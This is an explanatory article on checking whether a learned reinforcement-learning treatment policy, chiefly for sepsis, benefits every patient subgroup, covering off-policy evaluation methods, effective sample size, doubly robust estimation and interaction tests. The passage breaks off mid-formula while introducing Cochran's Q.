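# Testing whether a learned treatment policy benefits all patient subgroups

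## What is a learned treatment policy, and what can its average benefit hide?

A learned treatment policy is a rule, learned by a computer from the records of earlier patients, that recommends a treatment for each state a patient may be in. Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results may appear only much later. Researchers have built them for problems including sepsis, type 2 diabetes, mechanical ventilation and schizophrenia. Before a hospital uses one, somebody has to estimate whether patients would do better under it than under their clinicians' current decisions. That estimate is usually a single average over all patients, so it doesn't show whether the policy benefits both old and young patients, both women and men, or both people with several chronic diseases and people with none.

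### The parts of a policy

Sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, is the field's standard test case. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but how much to give and when is often unclear. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 patients, divided into four-hour steps. The *state* at each step summarises the patient's recorded vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. The *action* is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Each has five levels (none, plus the four quartiles of the doses that doctors gave), which makes 25 possible actions. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, and a *trajectory* is one patient's full sequence of states, actions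 and rewards.

A policy links states to actions. The learned policy does so explicitly. The clinicians' policy, called the behaviour policy in the technical literature, is the pattern of decisions by many doctors that produced the records, and it was never written down. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, point out that it contains poor decisions as well as good ones, because of lack of time, limited experience, patients' preferences or uncertainty about the best treatment.

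The *policy value* is the average total reward that patients would receive under a given policy. Suppose the reward is +1 for survival and -1 for death, given once at the end, as in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025). In the cohort that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21% of patients died, so the clinicians' policy has a value of 0.79 - 0.21 = 0.58 (ignoring the discount that many studies apply to later rewards). If 19% would have died under the learned policy, its value is 0.62. The *gain* is the difference between the two values in the same patients, here 0.04. With this reward, each percentage point increase in survival raises the value by 0.02.

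Some rewards are harder to convert into lives saved. The largest recent example is from the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived its policy from 3,608 patients in California and checked it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The patients were in septic shock and already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour the policy decides whether to start a second one, vasopressin. The reward combines death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure score and norepinephrine dose. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note that the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a fall in norepinephrine dose, so small credits repeated every hour can outweigh the penalty for dying. The reported gain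 of 31 reward points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) therefore doesn't measure lives saved. Kalimouttou and colleagues also found lower odds of death when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81), but this was an association in past records.

### Why evaluation starts from records

The direct way to learn a policy's value would be to treat many patients with it and average the results, but this could endanger patients. The policies learned by Gottesman and colleagues, for example, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data contain many bad outcomes after heavy treatment and almost no outcomes after light treatment. The algorithm then rates the rarely tried option above the one with a poor record. No ethics board would let a hospital test that recommendation on patients. *From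 Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), a later dosing study, also rules out testing its policy on live patients.

Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from records made under another, but these estimates can be wrong. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a sepsis dataset. Under some evaluation methods and rewards, policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned ones.

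A trial can come later, and it then tests small changes in care. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that tests a far simpler rule than the OVISS one. Each hospital alternates monthly between starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose (0.1 µg per kg of body weight per minute) and at a high one (0.4). Both thresholds lie within ordinary practice, doctors may depart from them, and an independent board reviews safety every six months. Even with an expected 2,050 patients, the trial has 80% power only to detect mortality differences of at least 5.4 percentage points. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their own rule prospectively, and they say bedside use would first need randomised trials.

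### What the average can hide

Write Δ for the overall gain and Δ with a subscript for the gain within a group. The overall gain is the group gains weighted by the groups' shares of patients:

Δ = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂

Suppose a policy raises survival by 3 percentage points in 80% of patients and lowers it by 4 points in the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.8 × 3 - 0.2 × 4 = +1.6 points. Among 1,000 patients, 24 more survive in the larger group and 8 more die in the smaller one, for a net gain of 16 lives. The positive average hides the harm to the smaller group. A hospital that used the policy only in the larger group, and left the other patients' treatment to their clinicians, would save 24 lives instead of 16.

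Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, built a case of this kind in a sepsis simulator, where the true effects are known because both policies can be run on the same simulated patients. The two policies were close to optimal and nearly identical, except that the existing one used mechanical ventilation somewhat less often and the proposed one used vasopressors somewhat less often. The proposed policy did better on average however long the treatment lasted, but simulated patients with diabetes did worse under it. The example proves only that this pattern is possible, but a small shift between two reasonable treatments was enough to produce it.

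It matters whether a policy's effect differs between groups only in size or also in sign. If one group gains 3 points and another gains 1, both are better off under the policy, and the difference is relevant to priorities and perhaps to fairness. If one gains 3 and the other loses 4, the policy should not treat the second group. A gain of 0.2 points is positive but may not justify the side effects or the cost, which a check of signs alone would miss. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by counting variation as clinically important when it is large enough to support different treatment recommendations for different patients. By that standard, 24 of the 65 reports it reviewed, all analyses of randomised trials, had found variation that was both credible and important.

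### Why gains differ between groups

Sometimes the treatment itself works differently in different patients. Peltan and colleagues recount that in an earlier randomised trial, adding vasopressin to norepinephrine helped only patients whose shock was less severe at the outset. If so, a policy that starts vasopressin in everyone would help the milder cases and do little for the rest. But the evidence for a difference between the two groups is fairly weak. Kalimouttou and colleagues give its p-value as 0.10, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

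Gains can also differ between groups when the drug works equally well in everyone, because the policy changes care more in one group than in another. The OVISS rule would start vasopressin in 87% of the external validation patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. The rule recommended it for 87% of patients in both the Boston and Pennsylvania datasets, but clinicians already gave it to nearly half of the patients in Boston and 24% in Pennsylvania. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 additional patients started on vasopressin meant 5 fewer deaths. The rule would then lower mortality by about 2 percentage points in Boston and 3 in Pennsylvania, with no difference in biology. A policy may not change a group's care at all. Peltan and colleagues expected about 600 of their 2,050 patients never to reach the lower norepinephrine threshold, and assumed that neither strategy would affect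 them. A difference of 5.4 points across the whole trial therefore requires a difference of nearly 8 points among the remaining patients.

How much a group gains from a learned policy depends on how good its existing care was, as well as how much the policy changes that care. Where clinicians already treat a group well, even a policy that changes many decisions can improve little. The OVISS results hint at this, since they were neutral among patients whose clinicians had started vasopressin within 12 hours, though this subset is smaller than the full cohort and the analysis could have missed a modest gain. Groups that need the same treatment can also gain unequally. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of grouping methods, notes that distinct environments can share the same optimal policy. If one group was already receiving the treatment that both need,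 it will gain less. That smaller gain is not a flaw in the policy, and the other group's gain will also shrink if clinicians improve its care.

Groups also differ in baseline risk, the risk of the bad outcome under current care. If 2% of a group die under current care, no policy can raise its survival by more than 2 percentage points. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* cites an invasive heart procedure that improves survival after a heart attack in patients at high predicted risk but not in those at low risk, and a lifestyle programme for pre-diabetes that helps high-risk patients far more than low-risk ones. Whether such a pattern counts as a difference between groups depends on how one measures the gain.

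### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose a policy cuts deaths by 20% in relative terms in both a low-risk and a high-risk group. In the low-risk group, the death rate falls from 10% to 8%, a gain of 2 percentage points. In the high-risk group, it falls from 40% to 32%, a gain of 8 points. The absolute benefit is therefore four times as large in the high-risk group, even though the relative benefit is the same. The last row of the table shows the reverse, with the same absolute gain as in the low-risk group but a different relative cut.

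| Group | Deaths, clinicians' policy | Deaths, learned policy | Absolute gain | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 20% |
| High risk, same relative cut | 40% | 32% | 8 points | 20% |
| High risk, same absolute gain | 40% | 38% | 2 points | 5% |

When subgroups have different baseline risks and the policy has any effect, the change in risk cannot be equal across them on both the absolute and relative scales. A claim that the benefit was "consistent across subgroups" is therefore incomplete without the scale. The direction of the effect does not depend on the scale, so a policy that raises deaths in a subgroup does so on both.

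Selby and colleagues use the established term *risk magnification* for absolute benefit that grows with baseline risk. Of the 23 analyses in their review that grouped patients by predicted risk and claimed unequal effects, 13 found them on the absolute scale only. In the other 10, the relative effect seemed to vary too, and in 2 of those only the patients at lowest risk had a relative benefit. A constant relative effect is therefore only a reasonable first guess. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* describes a treatment whose relative effect changed with age and was stronger in a subset of patients with few events.

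For a decision about a patient, the absolute scale matters more than the relative scale. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* gives the example of a hypothetical treatment that cuts everyone's risk by 25%. Overall, doctors must treat 50 patients to prevent one event, but the number is 20 for high-risk patients and 100 for the typical patient, so the overall figure describes neither. The gain in policy value is also an absolute measure, because it is one value minus another. It therefore tends to differ between groups with different baseline risks, even if the policy has the same relative effect on everyone.

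### The usual groups

A *stratum* is a group of patients who share one level of one characteristic, such as women. A *cell* combines levels of several characteristics, such as women over 75 with obesity. Each stratum contains many cells, so a loss confined to one cell can be averaged out in every stratum that contains it. Studies mostly report results by stratum, and the same few characteristics recur across studies.

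Age affects baseline risk more clearly than most patient characteristics do, and it may change how well a patient tolerates a drug. Kalimouttou and colleagues split their patients at 65, which puts a fit 66-year-old in the same group as a frail 90-year-old. Sex can matter because men and women differ in body size and physiology, or because clinicians treat them differently.

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, with obesity usually starting at 30. BMI deserves attention here because, in the trial that Peltan and colleagues describe, the norepinephrine threshold depends on body weight but the vasopressin dose is fixed at 0.03 units per minute. A 120 kg patient reaches the lower threshold at 12 µg of norepinephrine per minute and a 60 kg patient at 6 µg. The heavier patient then receives half as much vasopressin per kilogram. It is unknown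 whether this changes the outcome. The trial's prespecified characteristics include age, sex, chronic kidney disease and chronic cardiovascular disease, but not BMI. OVISS recorded height and weight but stratified its results only by age, sex and race.

Comorbidities are the other diseases a patient has. Researchers often summarize them with the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which weights chronic conditions by how strongly they predict death and adds up the weights of those the patient has. In the original version, a past heart attack counts 1 and a metastatic cancer counts 6. The OVISS researchers used a version that takes the conditions from diagnosis codes in administrative data and runs from 0 to 37. A high score can mean that a patient has a higher baseline risk, tolerates a drug less well, or already receives care that clinicians have adapted.

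The index measures recorded chronic illness, not how sick a patient currently is. In the OVISS data, the Pennsylvania patients had the lowest mean score, 2, and a hospital mortality of 43%. Patients in the multi-hospital eICU dataset averaged 5, and 28% of them died. Differences in how hospitals enter diagnosis codes may explain part of that contrast. The total score also doesn't show which diseases a patient has. Kidney disease and leukaemia can yield the same score, but only kidney disease is obviously relevant to a drug that acts on blood flow through the kidneys. In the simulation by Keramati and colleagues, the harm fell on patients with diabetes, and a count of comorbidities would have grouped them with everyone else who had one chronic disease.

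## How is a policy's benefit estimated within one subgroup?

The subgroup gain is the overall gain restricted to one group of patients. Write G for the group, s₀ for a patient's state at the first decision and R for the total reward. The definition, which Keramati and colleagues also use, is

Δ_G = E[R under the learned policy | s₀ in G] − E[R under the clinicians' policy | s₀ in G]

where E[… | s₀ in G] is the average over patients whose starting state puts them in the group. The records supply the second average directly, as the mean reward that the group's patients actually received. Analysts have to estimate the first, by reweighting the recorded patients, by modelling their future rewards, or by doing both.

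### Why groups need baseline variables

The definition sorts patients by their starting state because a policy can change anything that happens later. Suppose an analyst wants the gain among "ventilated patients", and the learned policy spares some patients the ventilator. For 100 patients, the results might look like this:

| Group | Deaths, clinicians' policy | Deaths, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
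| Ventilated | 20 of 40 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Never ventilated | 3 of 60 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Everyone | 23 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The learned policy keeps 20 patients off the ventilator, and deaths among them fall from 6 to 1. Outcomes for the other 80 don't change. Yet mortality among ventilated patients appears to rise by 20 percentage points, because the two columns cover different patients, and those who still need a ventilator under the learned policy are the sickest.

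Bodory, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Evaluating (weighted) dynamic treatment effects by double machine learning*, state the condition for treatment sequences in general. Group membership may depend on baseline characteristics, but among patients with the same baseline characteristics it must be unrelated to how they would fare under a given sequence. The group can even be, for example, "patients who received the drug at the first decision", as long as the recorded baseline characteristics account for who received it.

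Age and sex are suitable for defining subgroups because treatment doesn't change them. BMI and comorbidity are suitable only if they were recorded before treatment could affect them. A weight measured after several litres of intravenous fluid partly reflects treatment. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at discharge, so the codes may include complications of the treatment under study. An analyst can avoid both problems by using the admission weight and the diagnoses from earlier visits.

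### Importance sampling

Importance sampling weights each recorded patient by the probability that the learned policy would choose the treatments the patient received, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose them.

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy chooses treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) is the same probability for clinicians. If clinicians start vasopressin in one of four such patients and the policy would start it in all of them, a patient who received it gets a weight of 4 and a patient who didn't gets 0. After two decisions like this, the weight is 16 or 0. The estimated value in the group is the average of weight times reward over its n patients:

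V_G = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ, summed over the patients i in G

Subtracting the group's mean observed reward gives the subgroup gain.

The calculation needs complete trajectories and both sets of probabilities. The clinicians' probabilities usually have to be estimated with a model. Keramati and colleagues, working with real sepsis records, estimated them from the 100 most similar recorded states and assigned 0.01 to any treatment that appeared in none of them. This minimum limits the ratio at any one decision to 100. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) note that an unbiased estimate requires different patients from those whose data were used to learn the policy.

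Matsson and colleagues (2025) set out the method's two assumptions in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. The first is overlap, which means that in any given state, clinicians must sometimes have chosen each treatment the policy might recommend. The second is no unmeasured confounding, which means that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Both assumptions must hold within the subgroup. If clinicians give a drug to 30% of all patients but never to those over 85, the records contain no evidence about how the drug affects that group, however large the dataset.

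If both assumptions hold and the clinicians' probabilities are correct, the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many datasets. Any single estimate may still be far off. Jiang and Li warn that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In sepsis data where the true value had to lie between −100 and 100, Gottesman and colleagues obtained estimates that missed this range by many orders of magnitude. A step-wise version weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, which helps when rewards arrive along the way but changes nothing if the only reward is for survival at the end.

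### The weighted form, and why its subgroup values need not add up

Weighted, or self-normalised, importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V_G = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the patients in G

The result always lies within the range of the observed rewards. Jiang and Li describe this form as biased but consistent, meaning that its average differs from the true value in small samples, but the error disappears as the data grow.

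The drawback for subgroup work is that the group values no longer have to average to the overall value. In this invented example, each group has 50 patients:

| Group | Total weight | Value, clinicians' policy | Value, learned policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| B | 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |

The groups are equally large, so their gains cancel and the average gain is zero. But the overall estimate is +0.12, higher than the gain in either group. This apparent benefit arises entirely because group A has half of the patients but gets 80% of the weight. An analyst can correct the overall estimate by averaging the group values in proportion to patient numbers, which here gives 0.50.

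Using one normaliser for the whole dataset makes the parts add up, but it can distort the groups. Group A's weights average 80/50 = 1.6, so its value would be 1.6 × 0.70 = 1.12, which is impossible if the best reward is 1. Similarly, Knaus (2020) points out in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* that a single normalisation aimed at the average effect does not prevent extreme estimates for individuals. Published figures may also fail to add up because they come from different formulas. For example, Keramati and colleagues used the weighted form for their whole sepsis cohort and the basic form for the groups within it.

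### Effective sample size and unequal overlap

A group with thousands of patients can still contain very little information about the learned policy. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten patients with equal weights of 1 have an effective sample size (ESS) of 10. If nine of them have weights of 0.1 and one has a weight of 9.1, the weights still add up to 10, but the ESS is 100/82.9, or about 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient's outcome.

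Weights can be this uneven in real sepsis data. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report an ESS of 1.9 for their learned policy in 500 held-out patients, even after capping the ratio at each decision at 20. One patient carried two thirds of the total weight. If an analyst split this cohort by sex, that patient would dominate the result for their sex.

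The patients with non-zero weights may also be unusual. Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 in the whole dataset, because treatment has fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. In principle the weights can correct for this, but only if the treatment in some longer stays also matches the policy. An estimate for patients over 75 may in practice describe only the few who left intensive care, or died, within a day.

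Overlap can differ between groups, and modest differences at each decision compound. Suppose two groups have 500 patients each, every patient faces six decisions, and the policy recommends exactly one treatment each time. If clinicians in the first group choose that treatment 60% of the time, 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7% of patients, about 23, receive the recommended treatment at all six decisions. If clinicians in the second group choose it 80% of the time, 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% do, about 131 patients. With 13 decisions, the expected number of patients who match the policy throughout would be less than one in the first group and about 27 in the second.

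Keramati and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. The variance of a gain estimated by basic importance sampling is at most M² × (1/ESS − 1/n), where M is the largest absolute reward. With rewards of +1 and −1 and six decisions, the limit on the standard error is 0.20 (10 percentage points of survival) in the group with 60% agreement and about 0.08 (4 percentage points) in the group with 80%. The records therefore often hold the least evidence about the group whose care the policy would change most.

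Matsson and colleagues design their policies to choose only among the few treatments that clinicians most often use in each state. Allowing more of these treatments raises the effective sample size (ESS), but it also brings the policy closer to current care, so there is less benefit to find. Sharing information between subgroups can also make the estimates less variable, though it adds some bias.

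### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) replaces the search for matching patients with a series of regressions. Its central object is Q(s, a), the expected future reward of a patient who is in state s, receives treatment a now, and then receives whatever the learned policy recommends. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced the procedure, here written for rewards instead of their costs:

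1. Start with an arbitrary function Q₀.
2. For every recorded step, compute a target y = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)) from the latest version of Q. Here r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next recorded state, π(s′) is the treatment the learned policy would choose there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At a patient's last step, y is simply r.
3. Fit a regression that predicts y from the recorded state and treatment. This is the new Q.
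4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients in the group.

When the only reward comes at the end, the model learns in the first round which final states and treatments precede survival. Each later round carries that information back one more decision, until it reaches the starting state. To evaluate the clinicians' policy instead, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* replaces π(s′) in step 2 with the treatment the patient actually received next.

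Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses every recorded step, so a patient whose treatment matched the policy only once still contributes. It also doesn't require an estimate of how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. Researchers therefore often use it when the importance weights are unreliable. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) did so in a stroke registry where the effective sample size (ESS) was 0.21% of the cohort. Lee et al. point out that the ESS of the weights is not the sample size used to fit an FQE model.

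FQE still needs overlap. Matsson and colleagues note that methods of this kind have to extrapolate wherever the policy departs from recorded care. A regression returns a number for every patient, including an 88-year-old for whom the policy recommends a drug that no similar patient received, and a reader can't tell from the number that it is a guess. FQE also requires that the recorded state contain all confounders and that the regression be flexible enough to represent the true Q. Jiang and Li note that the bias from an unsuitable model is generally hard to measure from the data. To estimate the benefit in a subgroup, the model has to be right within that subgroup, which a good fit in the whole cohort doesn't guarantee.

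### How a shared model can even out the gains

Suppose that early vasopressin raises survival by 6 percentage points in younger patients and lowers it by 2 points in older ones, and that the two groups are equally large. An analyst fits one regression to all patients, with terms for age and treatment but no term that lets the treatment effect vary with age. The regression can fit a lower baseline survival for older patients, but it estimates only one treatment effect, which will be near +2 points. If the policy treats everybody, the analyst will report a gain of about 2 points in both age groups. The two estimates match because the regression assumes the same effect in both groups, and they hide the harm to older patients, who are half of the total.

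Flexible models such as random forests and neural networks can learn treatment effects that vary, but don't always. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, a 2017 study of single decisions, examined models that use the treatment as one more predictor. Some common algorithms can drop that predictor altogether, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Small groups are especially at risk, because a model can fit them badly with little loss of overall accuracy.

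Sepsis records provide some direct evidence of this problem. Chen, Song and Jordan (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, fitted a single linear Q function to a whole sepsis cohort. The prediction errors formed two separate peaks, at about −4 and +4, so the model's predictions were too high for one set of patients and too low for another. When an algorithm sorted patients into clusters, each with its own Q function, the errors formed one peak near zero. A shared linear model can therefore miss large differences between patients, but the clusters may not correspond to age, sex or any other familiar group, and a more flexible shared model might have done better.

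Fitting a separate model in each group removes the smoothing, but *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that subtracting one separately fitted model from another can create differences in effect that don't exist, particularly when outcomes follow a complicated pattern and the treatment effect a simple one. Each model makes its own errors, and the errors don't cancel. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025), policy-learning methods that assumed one homogeneous population relied on biased value functions and did worse, while a method that shared no information across groups gave more variable results than one that shared it.

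### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the outcomes of patients whose treatment agreed with the policy. For a single decision, each patient gets a score:

score = V̂(s) + ρ × (r − Q̂(s, a))

V̂(s) is the predicted reward under the learned policy, Q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward under the treatment the patient received, and ρ is the importance ratio for that decision. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for the recommended treatment and clinicians choose that treatment half the time, so ρ = 2. A patient who received it and survived scores 0.6 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4. A patient who received it and died scores 0.6 + 2 × (−1 − 0.6) = −2.6. A patient who received any other treatment scores 0.6, the model's prediction. Individual scores can fall outside the range of possible rewards, and only their averages are meaningful.

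Jiang and Li extend this to a sequence by working backwards from the last decision:

scoreₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γ × scoreₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The group's value is the average of its patients' scores at the first decision. Without further normalisation, the average of the group values, weighted by the number of patients in each group, equals the overall value.

In large samples, a doubly robust estimate is right if either the clinicians' probabilities or the outcome model is right. It still needs overlap and no unmeasured confounding. The correction can also undo smoothing by a model shared across subgroups. If the model predicts a value of 0.6 for older patients and the truth is 0.4, the outcomes of older patients who received the recommended treatments will fall short of the predictions, and the correction will pull the average down towards 0.4. This works only if enough patients in the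 subgroup received those treatments. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that doubly robust estimates, too, depend on the effective sample size.

Gottesman and colleagues found that a poor model and few matches can inflate the estimated benefit. In their setting, with discounted rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of about 50 meant that nobody died. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would have required zero mortality and stays less than half as long as usual. A weighted doubly robust estimate was partly inflated by the model's error and favoured the learned policy. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

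Analysts usually compute the scores by cross-fitting. They divide the patients into, say, five parts, fit the models on four of them, score the patients in the fifth, and repeat this with each part held out in turn until every patient has a score. This keeps a patient's own outcome from influencing the prediction it is used to correct. Knaus points out that the same scores can be used for every subgroup analysis. Researchers can average them by group, or regress them on group membership, instead of re-estimating everything within each group, as they commonly do.

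Knaus studied a single decision about training for unemployed people. Bodory and colleagues extend the approach to sequences of two treatments. In their simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 people, the 95% confidence intervals for a subgroup contained the true effect in only 81% to 90% of runs, which suggests some caution about the stated precision. Intensive care involves much longer sequences of decisions. For such sequences, Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid multiplying a ratio for every decision. They instead use how often one policy leads to a given state and treatment relative to the other. This is valid only if the current state contains everything relevant about the patient's past.

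| Approach | What the analyst does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fit | Fits one FQE model to everyone and averages its predictions by group | Real differences between groups shrink |
| Separate fits | Fits a new FQE model within each group | Chance differences appear, above all in small groups |
| Cross-fitted doubly robust scores | Fits shared models, corrects them with outcomes and averages the scores by group | Estimates become very noisy where few patients match the policy |

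The cross-fitted scores are the best default when each group has a reasonable effective sample size. When that size is tiny, an analyst can at least compare the joint fit with the separate fits. If the joint fit estimates a gain of 2 points for every group and the separate fits range from −5 to +8, the data don't support a claim that all groups benefit equally, although the wide range may be noise.

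### Two checks to run in each group

The first check is overlap. For each group, an analyst can list the number of patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout, the effective sample size, the largest weight and the average weight. The average should be close to 1 in every group, so the values of 1.6 and 0.4 in the earlier example would be a sign of too few matches or of wrong probabilities for the clinicians' choices. It also helps to compare the matching patients with the rest of their group on severity and length of stay. Where treatments are continuous settings, as on a ventilator, exact matches are very rare. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) instead measures how typical the policy's recommended settings are of the recorded combinations of state and treatment, and an analyst could average that measure by group.

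The second check compares the estimated value of the clinicians' policy with the mean reward the group received. Gottesman and colleagues made this comparison for their whole cohort, where a mortality of 21% implied a value of about 30, and their estimate for the physicians agreed. But overall agreement can hide errors within groups. Suppose that younger patients had a mean observed reward of 0.70 and older patients 0.40, with equal numbers in each group, and that FQE estimates 0.60 and 0.50. Both pairs average 0.55, so the overall check passes, but the error within each group is 0.10, which is larger than many of the gains that such studies try to detect. The check is informative for FQE and other models but not for importance sampling, because every patient has a weight of 1 under the clinicians' own policy and the estimate therefore always equals the observed mean.

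A model can pass in every group and still be wrong about the learned policy, because the check covers only treatments that clinicians chose. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a new policy can't be checked as directly because the records don't contain its long-run results. The paper instead checks predictions one step ahead. Among states with the same predicted value, that value should equal the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, when the learned policy chooses the treatment. An analyst could test this separately in older and younger patients. The test requires overlap at only one decision at a time, which is far easier to find than a full match, but small errors in the same direction at every step can still add up to a large one over a long stay.

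## How can one tell whether the benefit differs between subgroups?

Suppose an evaluation estimates that a learned policy would raise survival by 4.0 percentage points in men and 2.5 points in women. The standard errors, which measure how much the estimates typically vary from one sample of patients to another, are 1.5 and 2.0 points. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5% of samples when the true gain is zero. The estimated gain is significant in men, at 2.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.008), but not in women, at 1.25 (p = 0.21). These results are not evidence that the benefit differs between men and women.

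### Test the difference itself

The interaction test compares the two gains directly:

d = 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5

SE(d) = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5

z = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so p = 0.55

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.4 to 6.4 points, so men may gain up to about 6 points more than women, or women up to about 3 points more than men.

*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives this method for any two independent estimates and applies it to trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment cut the risk of fractures by 33% in trials of younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in trials of older women (p = 0.22). Although these results look quite different, the test of the difference gives p = 0.2. Group size alone can also make the benefit significant in one subgroup and not in another. In a hypothetical blood pressure trial in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*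 (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026), the drug cuts deaths by 27% in 500 older patients, which is significant, and by 29% in 260 younger ones, which isn't. The interaction test gives p = 0.89.

The error is easy to make because trials often show a significant effect in only one subgroup. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) simulated trials in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* and found this pattern in 7% to 64% of them, depending on the trial's characteristics. A short calculation shows why the figure can be so high. Suppose a study has 80% power for the overall gain, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. If it is split into two equal halves with identical true gains, each half has about 51% power. The chance that exactly one half reaches significance is then 2 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 50%.

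Overlapping confidence intervals can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that the benefits do not differ when they do. Gains of 6 and 1 points, each with a standard error of 1.5, have 95% intervals of 3.1 to 8.9 and −1.9 to 3.9. These overlap, but the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 2.1 and is significant (p = 0.02).

The formula for SE(d) assumes that no patient is in both groups, so an analyst using it should compare women with men, not with the whole cohort. For a comparison with the whole cohort, *Assessment of evidence against homogeneity in exhaustive subgroup treatment effect plots* (Bornkamp, Lu and Bretz, 2026) derives the variance of the difference as σ² × (1/n_G − 1/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the patients' individual scores, n_G is the group's size and n is the cohort's size. With 400 patients in a cohort of 2,000 and σ = 80 points, the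 standard error is 3.6 points, whereas treating the group and the cohort as separate samples would give 4.4.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) sets out the reporting standard for randomised trials, under which a report should give the estimated difference with its confidence interval, not only a p-value. The same advice suits policy evaluations, because a reader learns far more from an estimated difference of 1.5 points with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 6.4 than from p = 0.55 alone.

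### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, an analyst can use Cochran's Q, which measures how far the gains spread around their common average relative to their standard errors. Here are invented results for four age groups:

| Age | Gain (points) | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 to 64 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 65 to 79 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
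| 80 and over | −2.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

The common average weights each group by 1/SE², so that precise estimates count for more. It is 2.8 points here, and it need not equal the overall gain, which weights groups by their numbers of patients. The statistic is

Q = Σ (gain − average)² / SE²

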